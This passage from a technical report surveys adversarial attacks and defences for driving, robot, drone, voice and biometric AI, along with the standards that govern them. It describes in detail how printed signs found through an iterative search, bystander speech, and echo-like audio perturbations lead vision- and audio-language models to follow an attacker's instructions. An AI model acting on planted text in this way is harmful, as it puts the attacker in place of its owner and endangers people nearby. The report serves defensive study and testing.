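The simple filters in the driving comparison took about 20 milliseconds per picture, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 27 centimetres. Diffusion repair took one to two seconds, or 13 to 27 metres of travel. In Wang, Luo and colleagues' simulation, a car at that speed needed about 15 metres to brake, so the repaired picture could arrive too late for the car to stop in time. A robot using OpenVLA would miss 6 to 12 movements while waiting for the repair.

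*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) explains that the computation needed for purification grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps, and proposes a model that needs far fewer. Most defence research has not had to work within a car's time limits. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 115 papers on defences in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, and only 33 dealt specifically with autonomous systems.

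Speech and face login allow more time. With its usual three steps, AudioPure increased the processing time for a one-second recording from 0.10 to 1.02 seconds on a fast graphics card. That delay is noticeable but tolerable for a voice command or a login. On an ordinary processor, WaveGuard's Mel filter took 0.57 seconds, while DeepSpeech took 2.54 seconds to transcribe a recording. WaveGuard also needs two transcriptions, though they can run at the same time.

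The detail a filter removes can matter as much as the delay. A median filter three pixels wide erases a line one pixel thick, because the line fills only three of the nine pixels in each window. On a distant speed-limit sign, this could remove the stroke that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Testing with stop signs alone can't reveal this kind of misreading, because the detector has no other sign to confuse them with.

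Rounding has a similar effect on quiet speech. Rounding to multiples of 256 turns every sample below 128 into zero, so a passage whose peaks stay below 0.4% of the maximum level becomes silent. A soft voice across the room could lose the ends of its words, while speech recorded close to the microphone would sound almost normal.

A purifier could also make a face or voice more typical, because it rebuilds the input from patterns common in its training data. It could remove a scar or an unusual vowel that may distinguish one person from another. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a related problem in detecting synthetic voices. Purifiers for speech recognition are designed to keep the words intelligible, but they may remove the subtle traces of synthesis that deepfake detectors depend on. The paper proposes adjusting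 the strength of purification for each recording according to the detector's response.

Detectors don't alter the input, but they can reject clean inputs. If one command in 10,000 is adversarial and the detector rejects 1% of clean commands, it will reject about 100 clean commands for every attack. Hussain and colleagues therefore recommend Mel inversion for voice assistants, because it caught the most adversarial recordings under adaptive attack when the threshold allowed almost no false alarms.

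## Text and speech in the surroundings taken as instructions

A plainly printed sign can mislead a robot if one model both interprets the camera image and follows written instructions. The model processes the owner's instruction and the image together, so words in the scene can influence its decision much as the owner's words do. The sign contains no perturbation for a filter or purifier to remove.

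An adversarial patch distorts the visual features that a model computes, but with a sign, the model may read every word correctly and be wrong only about whether the sign has authority over it. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) calls this the problem of semantic authority. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) explains that the underlying weakness, which predates robots with language models, is that language models can't reliably distinguish data from instructions. Researchers first studied this with commands hidden in web pages and documents, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

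### Signs that redirect drones and cars

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for signs that would change a machine's decision in three tasks:

- a drone choosing between a crowded rooftop and an empty one for an emergency landing
- CloudTrack, drone software that looks for a vehicle matching a description, here a police car
- DriveLM, a research driving agent that answers questions about camera images and then picks an action, such as braking.

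In each task, a general vision-language model made the decision. The researchers tested two 2024 models, the proprietary GPT-4o and the open InternVL2.5 8B. They assumed an attacker who knows the task and the model's written prompt, can query the model in advance, and can place a sign in view, but can't see the model's parameters or touch the vehicle.

The attacker looks for the sign s that solves

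maximise Σ over i of [ 1 if f(p, xᵢ with s) = y*, otherwise 0 ]

Here p is the prompt, each xᵢ is a different image of the scene, and y* is the decision the attacker wants. As in expectation over transformation (EOT), one design has to work across many views. But this sum is a count of successes, so it has no useful gradient, and there are too many possible phrases to try them all. Burbano and colleagues therefore split the search into two stages.

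The first stage produces a list of about ten candidate phrases. A second language model, run by the attacker, receives a description of the task, the target's prompt and the attacker's goal, and proposes a short phrase. The program puts the phrase on the training images in high-contrast colours, queries the target model and sends the result to the attacker's model, which then proposes another phrase.

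The second stage chooses a phrase from the list, a letter colour and, for two of the tasks, a background colour. It samples combinations of these, keeps the ones that succeed most often, and samples more heavily from similar combinations in the next round. The colours can decide whether the attack succeeds. In one driving scene, DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign with the word "Proceed" but, for reasons the researchers don't know, drove on when the same word appeared in different colours.

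*CHAI*'s introduction and UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) give success rates of 81.8% for driving, 68.1% for landing and 95.5% for tracking. The tables in the revised paper give 81.8%, 72.8% and 92.0% for GPT-4o, so the first landing and tracking figures probably come from an earlier version. All these rates measure how often the model wrongly gave the attacker's chosen answer on images that the search had used. The table shows the results on new images, with and without the sign.

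| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

In the driving task, the sign increased how often GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer by about 80 percentage points. The increase was only 18 points for InternVL2.5, which often gave that answer without the sign. Burbano and colleagues say the attack transferred better to GPT-4o because that model is better at recognizing text. If they are right, improving a model's ability to read can make it easier to attack.

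They also compared their signs with SceneTAP, an earlier method that designs a sign for one image in a single attempt. On the images used in the search, SceneTAP's success rates with GPT-4o were 6.3% for landing, 55.7% for driving and 77.0% for tracking. So the longer search helped a lot for landing but fairly little for tracking, where almost any police-like label seems to help.

Designing a separate sign for each landing image raised success on those images to 84.4%, but the signs worked on only 48.4% of new images. An ordinary optimised patch did much worse on the landing task, succeeding in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image and in 40% when it covered 64%. The patch was tested on a third model, LLaVA, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Patches have been very effective against VLA models that output movements directly.

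### From photographs to a moving vehicle

Two of the tests went beyond single images. In a flight simulator, a drone always landed on the safer of two roofs when there was no attack. When the other roof, which was covered in debris, had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone landed there in 92% of runs, a failure of the whole simulated system.

The researchers also printed signs and placed them in a university hallway, either on another vehicle or beside the route of a small robotic car. GPT-4o output the attacker's chosen driving command in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the vehicle and 92.5% with the sign beside the route, compared with 4.3% without a sign. The corresponding figures for InternVL2.5 were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. In one case, GPT-4o generated an explanation that mentioned the risk of hitting something by moving forward, then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward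 was safe.

The hallway control removed both the sign and the object carrying it. A blank sign on the same object would have shown more clearly how much of the effect came from the words. Tests in other languages give some evidence that the words mattered. In the published examples, Chinese and Spanish signs that looked different from the English one but had the same meaning also made DriveLM turn left.

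Burbano and colleagues took their driving images from a public research dataset and did not test a production car. The whole study used little more than a hundred images. A commercial car may also have separate collision-avoidance software that doesn't read signs. Most published stickers failed on the commercial cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues drove past them, which is a good reason not to apply *CHAI*'s rates to cars on the road.

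Some of the signs in *CHAI* are claims rather than commands. "Safe to land" describes a roof, and a police label falsely describes a civilian car. A robot that refused every order from a sign could still believe these claims, so it also has to judge whether the text is credible.

### Commands from the wrong speaker

Speech-language models take in sound directly and produce a reply or an action. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026) tested whether such models act on a bystander's words. Their benchmark includes 400 commands for tools with real consequences, each in three versions. In the first, the user sets the scene and gives the command from nearby. In the second, the user sets the scene, but a more distant voice gives the command after a 0.6-second pause. The third is typed text. The model should use the tool in the first and third versions and stay silent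 in the second.

| Model | Right tool, user's voice | Right tool, typed text | Silent, bystander's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-R1.1 | 96% | 97% | 1% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 80% | 71% | 7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77% | 81% | 1% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 53% | 44% | 14% |

Kimi-Audio's 14% was the best result of the six models tested, but it may partly reflect its general difficulty with tools. Step-Audio almost always recognised the command but hardly ever took account of who had given it. A spoken reply also counts as failing to stay silent, so the models may not have carried out all the remaining commands. The voices were synthetic, and the second version changed the speaker, the distance and the timing together. But the bystander did nothing to deceive the model, so a deliberate attacker might succeed more often.

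A model can also mistake two speakers for one. If a user asks about ordering a new dish and a companion suggests the usual one, the model may respond as if the user had changed their mind. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that five models handled such interruptions correctly in only 19% to 24% of cases. Adding to the prompt that several people were present raised one model's score from 24% to 37%, mainly because the model began to ignore every second remark.

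Much like GPT-4o with the signs, the models in both studies interpreted the words correctly but did not account for their source. Speech gives some evidence of its source through the voice's pitch, direction and distance, while a printed sign gives almost none.

An attacker can also combine this weakness with an ordinary perturbation. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker alters a recording that the user later gives to an assistant, such as a meeting to be summarised. The perturbation resembles natural echo, so the user doesn't hear a command. It makes the model write the attacker's instruction into its own response and then act on it. The attacker needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one, but doesn't need to know the user's request. Across 13 models,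 average success rates were between 79% and 96% on requests that hadn't been used to create the perturbation. The attack also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure take unauthorised actions.

### Transcribers and face matchers

A plain speech recogniser transcribes speech without deciding whose instructions to follow. If someone in the background tells an assistant to send an email, the correct output is that sentence. Only the software that receives the transcript can act on it. Carlini and colleagues' distorted commands worked on phones because the assistant treated whatever followed the wake word as a request from the phone's owner.

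Passing the transcript to a language model therefore brings the weakness back, even if every word is transcribed correctly. A meeting assistant that can both summarise and send messages might carry out an instruction it was only supposed to summarise. The transcript also leaves out the sound of the voices. *Voice Agents* (2026) describes diarization, which labels each stretch of speech with its speaker and can restore some of the lost information.

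A biometric matcher is simpler still, because it only compares embeddings. If someone held up a card with a written request to be let in, the words might affect the similarity score, as any pattern might, but the matcher has no step that could process them as an instruction. The same is true of a voice matcher when someone says "accept this speaker".

This changes if a language model can override the result. Suppose a building uses such a model to handle visitors whom the matcher rejects, and the model receives the camera image. A card with a written claim that the visitor has permission could then influence whether the door opens. If the language model only explains the matcher's decision to a guard, the card can make the explanation wrong but can't open the door by itself. These examples are inferred from how the systems work, not taken from tests.

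### Separating content from authority

The most direct defence is to separate what the sensors report from what the owner has ordered. The robot may use a sign as evidence about the scene, but only an authorised channel can set its goals. Marking the two kinds of text in the prompt is a start, but it works only if the model follows the marks. Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, tested five models and found that system prompts had mixed results. Models that followed instructions better also tended to be worse at ignoring an attacker's spoken instructions, although five models are too few to establish a general rule.

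Setting the limits in ordinary software outside the model separates instructions from surrounding text and speech more firmly. The survey of embodied agents recommends specifying what each kind of content may change, which skills it may trigger and whether it can affect safety rules. A car can't ignore every sign its owner didn't mention, because it has to obey stop signs. One rule would let signs make the car more cautious but never less. This would have blocked a sign telling the car to drive into a crossing, but a false stop sign would still stop the car, and a road worker couldn't wave it past an obstacle.

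Looking for malicious text is less promising because *CHAI*'s signs contain ordinary phrases, and *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) describes attack text that looks just like a safety notice or an operating label. Burbano and colleagues suggest adapting certified defences against patches. Double masking, one such defence, would also mask readable words, but its guarantee fails in any scene where the right action depends on one real sign, because some of the masks hide that sign.

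### Checking the source

Developers can train a voice assistant to check whether a request was meant for it and whether the voice belongs to an authorised user. Zhang, Hu and Sun trained Qwen3-Omni on pairs of examples with the same words, where the model should act if the user spoke them and stay silent if a bystander did. On new examples, it stayed silent for 91.3% of the bystanders' commands and chose the right tool for every nearby command from the user. These examples used the same voices and tools as the training, so the model may do worse with others. It also learned to treat distance as a reason to stay silent, and ignored 60% of the user's own commands when they sounded far away. This was intended for a wearable device, but it would irritate people using a kitchen assistant from across the room.

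Lee and colleagues show why the training pairs matter. After training on interruptions alone, their model handled 82% of them correctly but also reported an interruption in 86% of recordings where one person spoke all the words. It had learned to recognise what interruptions usually contain rather than the change of voice. Adding ordinary conversations and recordings of one voice speaking the same ambiguous words reduced the false reports to 16%. The trained model handled 83% of synthetic interruptions correctly, but only 60% of real ones.

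A source check also fails if a recording or an adversarial perturbation fools the voice matcher. It doesn't stop an altered file that the user uploads, because the request to process the file is genuine. *Voice Agents* points out that knowing who spoke doesn't establish what that person is allowed to do. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes cases in which one person asks for an action that only another person may approve. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 76.0% of the English cases correctly and Gemini 3.5 Flash 79.2%. The strongest models still made mistakes about speakers' roles when they received clean transcripts, so better speech recognition alone won't prevent these errors.

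Source checks work less well for signs than for speech. A household can list the people whose spoken instructions count, but Burbano and colleagues note that a public street or a disaster area has no such list. UC Santa Cruz says the group plans to study how to authenticate written instructions. Even with a working method, most of the signs a car needs to obey would have to carry the authentication, or the car would have to trust unmarked ones.

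### Checking the action

An independent safety check can stop a harmful action without determining who ordered it. In the hallway test, a distance sensor with its own control over the motor could have stopped the car, whatever GPT-4o output in response to the sign. A drone could use a depth camera to check for debris before landing. The same kind of check applies to any machine that moves, but each machine needs its own limits, because a car's safe distance would keep a robot arm from touching the objects it handles.

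The check has to be independent of the text, because a second language model that reads the same sign or transcript could make the same mistake as the first. A simple rule based on measured distance or speed avoids this problem but can't detect harm that isn't physical. It wouldn't stop a drone from following the wrong car, which is no more dangerous than following the right one, or stop a system from sending a private file.

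Those cases need a check against the user's task. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) describes Task Shield, which checks whether each instruction and tool call serves the user's stated objective. If the user asked only for a summary of a meeting, sending a file would fail this check, even if someone in the recording told the assistant to send it. The check is less useful when the false instruction resembles the task, as when a drone looking for a police car finds the word "police" on the wrong car. For purchases, messages and door locks, the assistant can also ask the owner to confirm on a phone instead of aloud.

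## Testing rules and operating limits in each field

A voice assistant can wait while its owner confirms a purchase on a phone, but a car approaching a junction has to act within a second or so. A defence that suits one machine may therefore be useless in another, however accurate it is. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 73.68% of the practitioners raised adversarial attacks as a concern, and many objected that adversarial training needs a lot of computation and can add delays that are too long for a car. The sample was probably small, since the published percentages would fit 14 people out of 19.

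Adversarial training changes a network's parameters but not its size, so the network runs as fast as before unless the developer enlarges it to recover lost accuracy. The objection about delay therefore seems mostly mistaken. Delays come from defences that do extra work on every input.

### Delay in metres and missed movements

Xiang and colleagues timed double masking and a faster version with fewer, larger masks. The faster version cut the time per picture from 672.4 to 78.8 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

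*PatchCURE* reaches almost the same accuracy with hardly any delay. In an ordinary network, each internal feature draws on the whole picture, so a patch can affect all of them. The fastest version of PatchCURE computes features separately for strips 32 pixels wide, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. It then masks the features instead of the picture, so only the small final part of the network has to run many times. On one workstation graphics card, it processed 189.9 pictures a second, compared with 191.7 for an undefended network and 2.1 for double masking on whole pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 83.7% to 78.3%.

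A car travelling at speed v covers v · t metres during a delay of t seconds, so

stopping distance = v · t + v² / 2a

where a is how hard it brakes. If a is 6 metres per second squared, braking alone takes about 15 metres at 30 miles an hour and 82 metres at 70. The table shows what each defence adds, and how many movements a robot would miss at OpenVLA's rate of six a second.

| Defence | Certified accuracy | Time per picture | Car at 30 mph | Car at 70 mph | Robot movements missed |
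|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double masking, 36 masks | 62.2% | 672 ms | 9.0 m | 21.0 m | 4 |
| Double masking, fewer masks | 44.3% | 79 ms | 1.1 m | 2.5 m | less than 1 |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 44.2% | 5 ms | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | less than 1 |

The slowest defence lengthens the stopping distance by 60% at 30 miles an hour but by only 26% at 70, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The comparison is rough because PatchCURE's time comes from batches of four pictures, and all three defences classified photographs of single objects, which is easier than finding a sign in a street.

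The figures for robots assume that a separate classifier checks each picture before the robot's model receives it. A robot using a model such as FastWAM, which produces 32 commands at once, could keep moving during the check, but its commands would be based on an older picture.

Using 36 processors could shorten the delay by handling all 36 masked copies at once, since the copies don't depend on each other. A drone has neither the battery nor the space for that many processors. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) warned that even one extra model for detecting attacks may be too much for a vehicle's computer. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) found that the need to keep the added load negligible was recognised in only two of the eight defences it reviewed.

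Speech services and online face logins can run in a data centre, where cost is the main limit. A defence that cuts processing from 191.7 to 2.1 pictures per second needs about 90 times as many machines to handle the same traffic.

### What the machine does when it is unsure

A detector is useful only if the machine has something safe to do after an alarm. A car can slow down or stop, though stopping in a fast lane creates a new danger. It can also ask the driver to take over. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts its own emergency manoeuvre. At 60 kilometres an hour the car travels 167 metres in that time, so a handover is too slow to correct an error that lasts half a second.

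A factory robot arm can usually stop in place, unless it is holding something heavy over a person. A drone has to keep flying, and even hovering depends on sensors that may be under attack. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe SpecGuard, which filters false sensor data so a drone can continue its mission, and report a recovery rate of 92%. A face login can prompt the user for another picture or a PIN, and a voice assistant can prompt the user to repeat the command.

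The number of false alarms depends on how often the machine makes a decision:

false alarms per hour = decisions per hour × false alarm rate

If a car checks 20 frames a second and its detector wrongly flags one clean frame in 1,000, the detector produces 72 false alarms an hour. At the same error rate, a robot checking six images a second gets about 22 an hour, and someone who uses a biometric login twice a day gets one about every 500 days. The car can wait for five suspicious frames in a row before it reacts, but that takes a quarter of a second, during which it travels about 3.4 metres at 30 miles an hour.

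Human supervision also varies between uses. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (2022), in *Security of AI-Systems*, rates an AI system as low risk on this point if it only advises a human expert, medium risk if an expert observes its decisions, and high risk if it acts alone. By that scale, a face matcher at a border gate with an officer present is lower risk than the same matcher on an unattended door, and speech recognition is lower risk when a person reads the transcript than when a machine carries out the command. The guidance also treats unlimited queries as a high risk, though it notes that limiting them doesn't stop attacks that need only one attempt.

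### Scoring defences by practical need

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues turned limits like these into a score, the Autonomous Systems Adversarial Defense Score (AS-ADS). They started from a drone that has to find armed vehicles, some of them camouflaged with adversarial patterns, and derived four needs: a fast response (R), the ability to handle new attacks (A), output that a human operator can interpret (I), and low use of computing power and energy (E). Each gets a mark between 0 and 1, and

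AS-ADS = 5 · (R + A + I + E) / 4

rounded to the nearest half. For speed, a defence gets 0 if it works only on batches of stored data and 1 if it runs in real time on the machine's own hardware. Of the 30 defences they scored, the only one to get 5 finds a patch and fills the area in from its surroundings. They list it at 11 milliseconds and 0.9 watts. The diffusion purifier DiffPure got 2.

The idea behind the scoring is sound, but some of the marks are wrong. Xiang and colleagues' double masking scored 4.5, with full marks for speed and for handling new attacks. The marks are based on a time of 18 milliseconds and a certified accuracy of 83.9%, but the method took 672.4 milliseconds at its most accurate setting, and 83.9% is its accuracy on clean pictures. Changing the speed mark to 0.25, the scale's mark for high latency, lowers the score to 3.5. The review's text also rates certified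 defences as poor at handling new attacks, and a mark of 0.25 there would lower the score further, to 2.5. Two other defences have final scores that don't follow from their marks.

Because AS-ADS averages its marks for four needs, a defence that can't run in real time could still score 3.75 if it did perfectly on the other three. Tests for cars need to set a fixed limit on delay first, then rank only the defences that meet it. AS-ADS also doesn't score false alarms or resistance to adaptive attacks, although only three of the eight defences in the 2022 driving review had been tested against one.

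The scoring method would carry over to other fields if its criteria were changed to suit them. For a face login, the share of genuine users rejected should probably replace the operator's ability to interpret the output, and a half-second delay should barely lower the score.

### Rules for vehicles and robots

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a new type of car in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer must run a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and test its protections before approval. An annex lists threats to consider, mostly attacks on servers, wireless links, software updates and messages inside the car. The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include stickers meant to make the car misread a stop sign. But a manufacturer could argue that the stickers aren't a cyber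 threat because they never touch the car's electronics.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system can't handle the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats. It therefore covers a stereo camera that misjudges the regular stripes of a fence, but not the same error caused by someone projecting stripes onto a car. Engineers can still test both on the same track.

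ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it write an assurance argument, a structured case that the AI is safe enough for its role, with evidence for each claim. The evidence could include results from adversarial tests, but the document doesn't list attacks that a car must withstand.

For industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025 relies on measures such as protective stops, guards, and limits on speed and force. These can work whatever the robot's model outputs, so they are useful against adversarial patches even though the standard wasn't written to address such attacks. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements, but they cover unauthorised access to the robot's controls, which an attacker doesn't need to place a patch in view of the robot's camera.

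The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is broader. Where the risks justify it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This seems to cover a printed patch that makes a robot arm swing towards a worker, but the regulation doesn't specify how to test whether a system can withstand such an attack.

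### Two error rates for biometrics

Biometrics has the most developed test. ISO/IEC 30107-3 explains how to measure whether a system detects presentation attacks, using two error rates:

APCER = attacks of one type classified as genuine / all attacks of that type

BPCER = genuine presentations classified as attacks / all genuine presentations

APCER and BPCER stand for attack presentation classification error rate and bona fide presentation classification error rate. Laboratories calculate APCER separately for each type of attack because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system wrongly accepts none of 100 printed photographs, 2 of 100 replayed videos and 60 of 100 silicone masks. The average is about 21%, but an attacker who uses a mask would succeed 60% of the time.

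The standard leaves the choice of attacks to the tester, so a laboratory may include adversarial glasses. A laboratory that does would need to test the whole system as well as the attack detector, because an attack with the glasses succeeds only if the detector accepts the wearer as a live person and the matcher then accepts the wrong identity. The standard defines a separate rate for this, the share of impostor attacks that the complete system accepts.

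In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 82 algorithms for detecting face presentation attacks. The tests covered both impersonation and evasion, with nine types of attack, including photographs and masks. Some algorithms caught two or three types well, but none caught all nine. NIST's description does not mention patterns optimised to fool the algorithms.

The European specification CEN/TS 18099 (2024) covers digital injection attacks. It separates how the attacker gets data into the system, for example through a virtual camera, from what the data show, such as a deepfake. ISO and IEC have been preparing an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456. An adversarially altered photograph could serve as the injected data, and it would be a harder test than a printed one because it would lose no detail to printing.

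### No equivalent test for speech recognition

No published standard appears to require a comparable security test for speech recognition. Voice identification does have a standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, which applies to voices as well as faces. ASVspoof 5, a 2024 research competition for detecting fake voices, was the first in its series to include adversarial attacks. Neither the standard nor the competition measures whether a hidden command changes a transcript.

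The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers smart-home voice assistants and lists them among the products that need stricter assessment. Its main duties, which apply from December 2027, include assessing cybersecurity risks, but the Act does not set any test with ultrasound, lasers or altered audio.

| Rule or test | Field | Optimised adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | vehicles | permitted, not named |
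| ISO 21448 | vehicles | absent, since attacks are out of scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | vehicles | permitted as evidence |
| ISO 10218:2025 | robots | absent |
| EU Machinery Regulation | robots | permitted, not named |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | face and voice identification | permitted as an attack type |
| NIST test of 2023 | face identification | absent |
| CEN/TS 18099 | biometrics | permitted as injected data |
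| Cyber Resilience Act | voice assistants | permitted, not named |

None of them requires such examples.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article sets no maximum success rate for such attacks and no method for measuring one.

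Cars are also largely outside the Act, which leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval laws. The Commission only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, a robot's AI is high-risk if the machine needs an outside assessment before sale and the AI is either a safety component or the machine itself. Software that stops an arm when a person comes near could qualify, but a model that only chooses which cup to pick up might not. The amended text may differ, so robot makers should check it.

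For biometrics, the Act distinguishes remote identification from verification. Remote identification finds out who people are without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by searching a database. It is high-risk, and the Act bans most live use of it by police in public places. Systems used only for verification, such as phone logins and passport gates, are exempt from the high-risk category, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them. This exemption suits adversarial robustness poorly, because an impostor wearing adversarial glasses gains most from fooling a login. The Act's categories are based on the danger a system poses to the people it watches, and an unreliable login mainly endangers the account holder.

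Ordinary speech recognition isn't high-risk, but it can become part of a high-risk system, such as one that sorts emergency calls by urgency, where a transcription error could delay an ambulance.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as remote identification, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

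### What could carry over in testing

Reporting results by attack type would help every field. In the tests of sign-hiding stickers on commercial cars, a biometric laboratory would have given more prominence to the two designs that always worked than to the average success rate of 6.67%. A speech test could list ultrasound, lasers, altered music and a bystander's voice separately. It could also report how often each product carried out the attacker's command and how often it refused a genuine one.

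The number of trials should appear beside each rate. If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 trials but 63% after three, the number of runs each sticker design got on each car.

The automotive practice of arguing for the safety of the whole system could carry over to biometrics and robotics. A bank might claim that a stranger can't open a customer's account with a false face. It would need evidence about the matcher, the liveness check, the signed camera data, the limit on retries and the PIN required when the match is uncertain. Testing only the liveness check would leave most of that claim unsupported. A robot maker could similarly argue that no picture can cause an injury, relying mainly on the speed limit and the protective stop, which are easier to test than the model.

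Both practices need to change to suit optimised attacks. A printed photograph is the same attack on every product, but an attacker redesigns adversarial glasses for each face matcher. If a laboratory reused one set of glasses, vendors could pass by training their systems to reject that set. The test should instead fix the attacker's resources, for example 40 hours, 1,000 queries and an ordinary printer, and let the laboratory design a new attack for each product. This would cost more and give less repeatable results, since a more skilled team would find more weaknesses.
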